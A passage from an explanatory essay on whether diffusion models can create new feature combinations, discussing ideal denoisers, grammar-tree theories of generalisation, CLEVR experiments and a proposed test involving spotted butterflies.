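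Even a denoiser that had learned the true distribution exactly would not create new pairings. Its restored images would follow the same distribution as real ones, so a spotted butterfly would appear only as often as it does in real images. In the tree theory's small grammar described earlier, noise can move the part 12 from class P to class Q because the rules allow it in both, but the ideal denoiser never produces the illegal string 1212, however much noise is added.

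Trees do explain how a model can generate huge numbers of new samples. Favero and colleagues' networks learned the rules from a tiny fraction of the legal strings. Nearly every string they generate is therefore new as a whole, but each step in its tree follows a rule that appeared many times in the training strings. Networks trained on too little data generate illegal strings that also contain new pairings, but these pairings are errors like the three-armed shirts.

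The forward-backward experiments also concern the wrong noise levels for this question. They show that details can stay the same while the class changes. The CLEVR models could draw new combinations only if the larger elements, the objects and their locations, were independent of each other at high noise. Even a model that reused texture perfectly across classes might be unable to add a fourth object to a scene.

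The evidence is therefore good that diffusion models can generate new samples of familiar kinds, and that they can combine features in new ways under particular conditions. None of the experiments tested attributes that were absent from the training images. A direct test for the leopard's spots would be to remove every spotted butterfly from the training set, train a new model and see whether noise still turns leopards into spotted butterflies.
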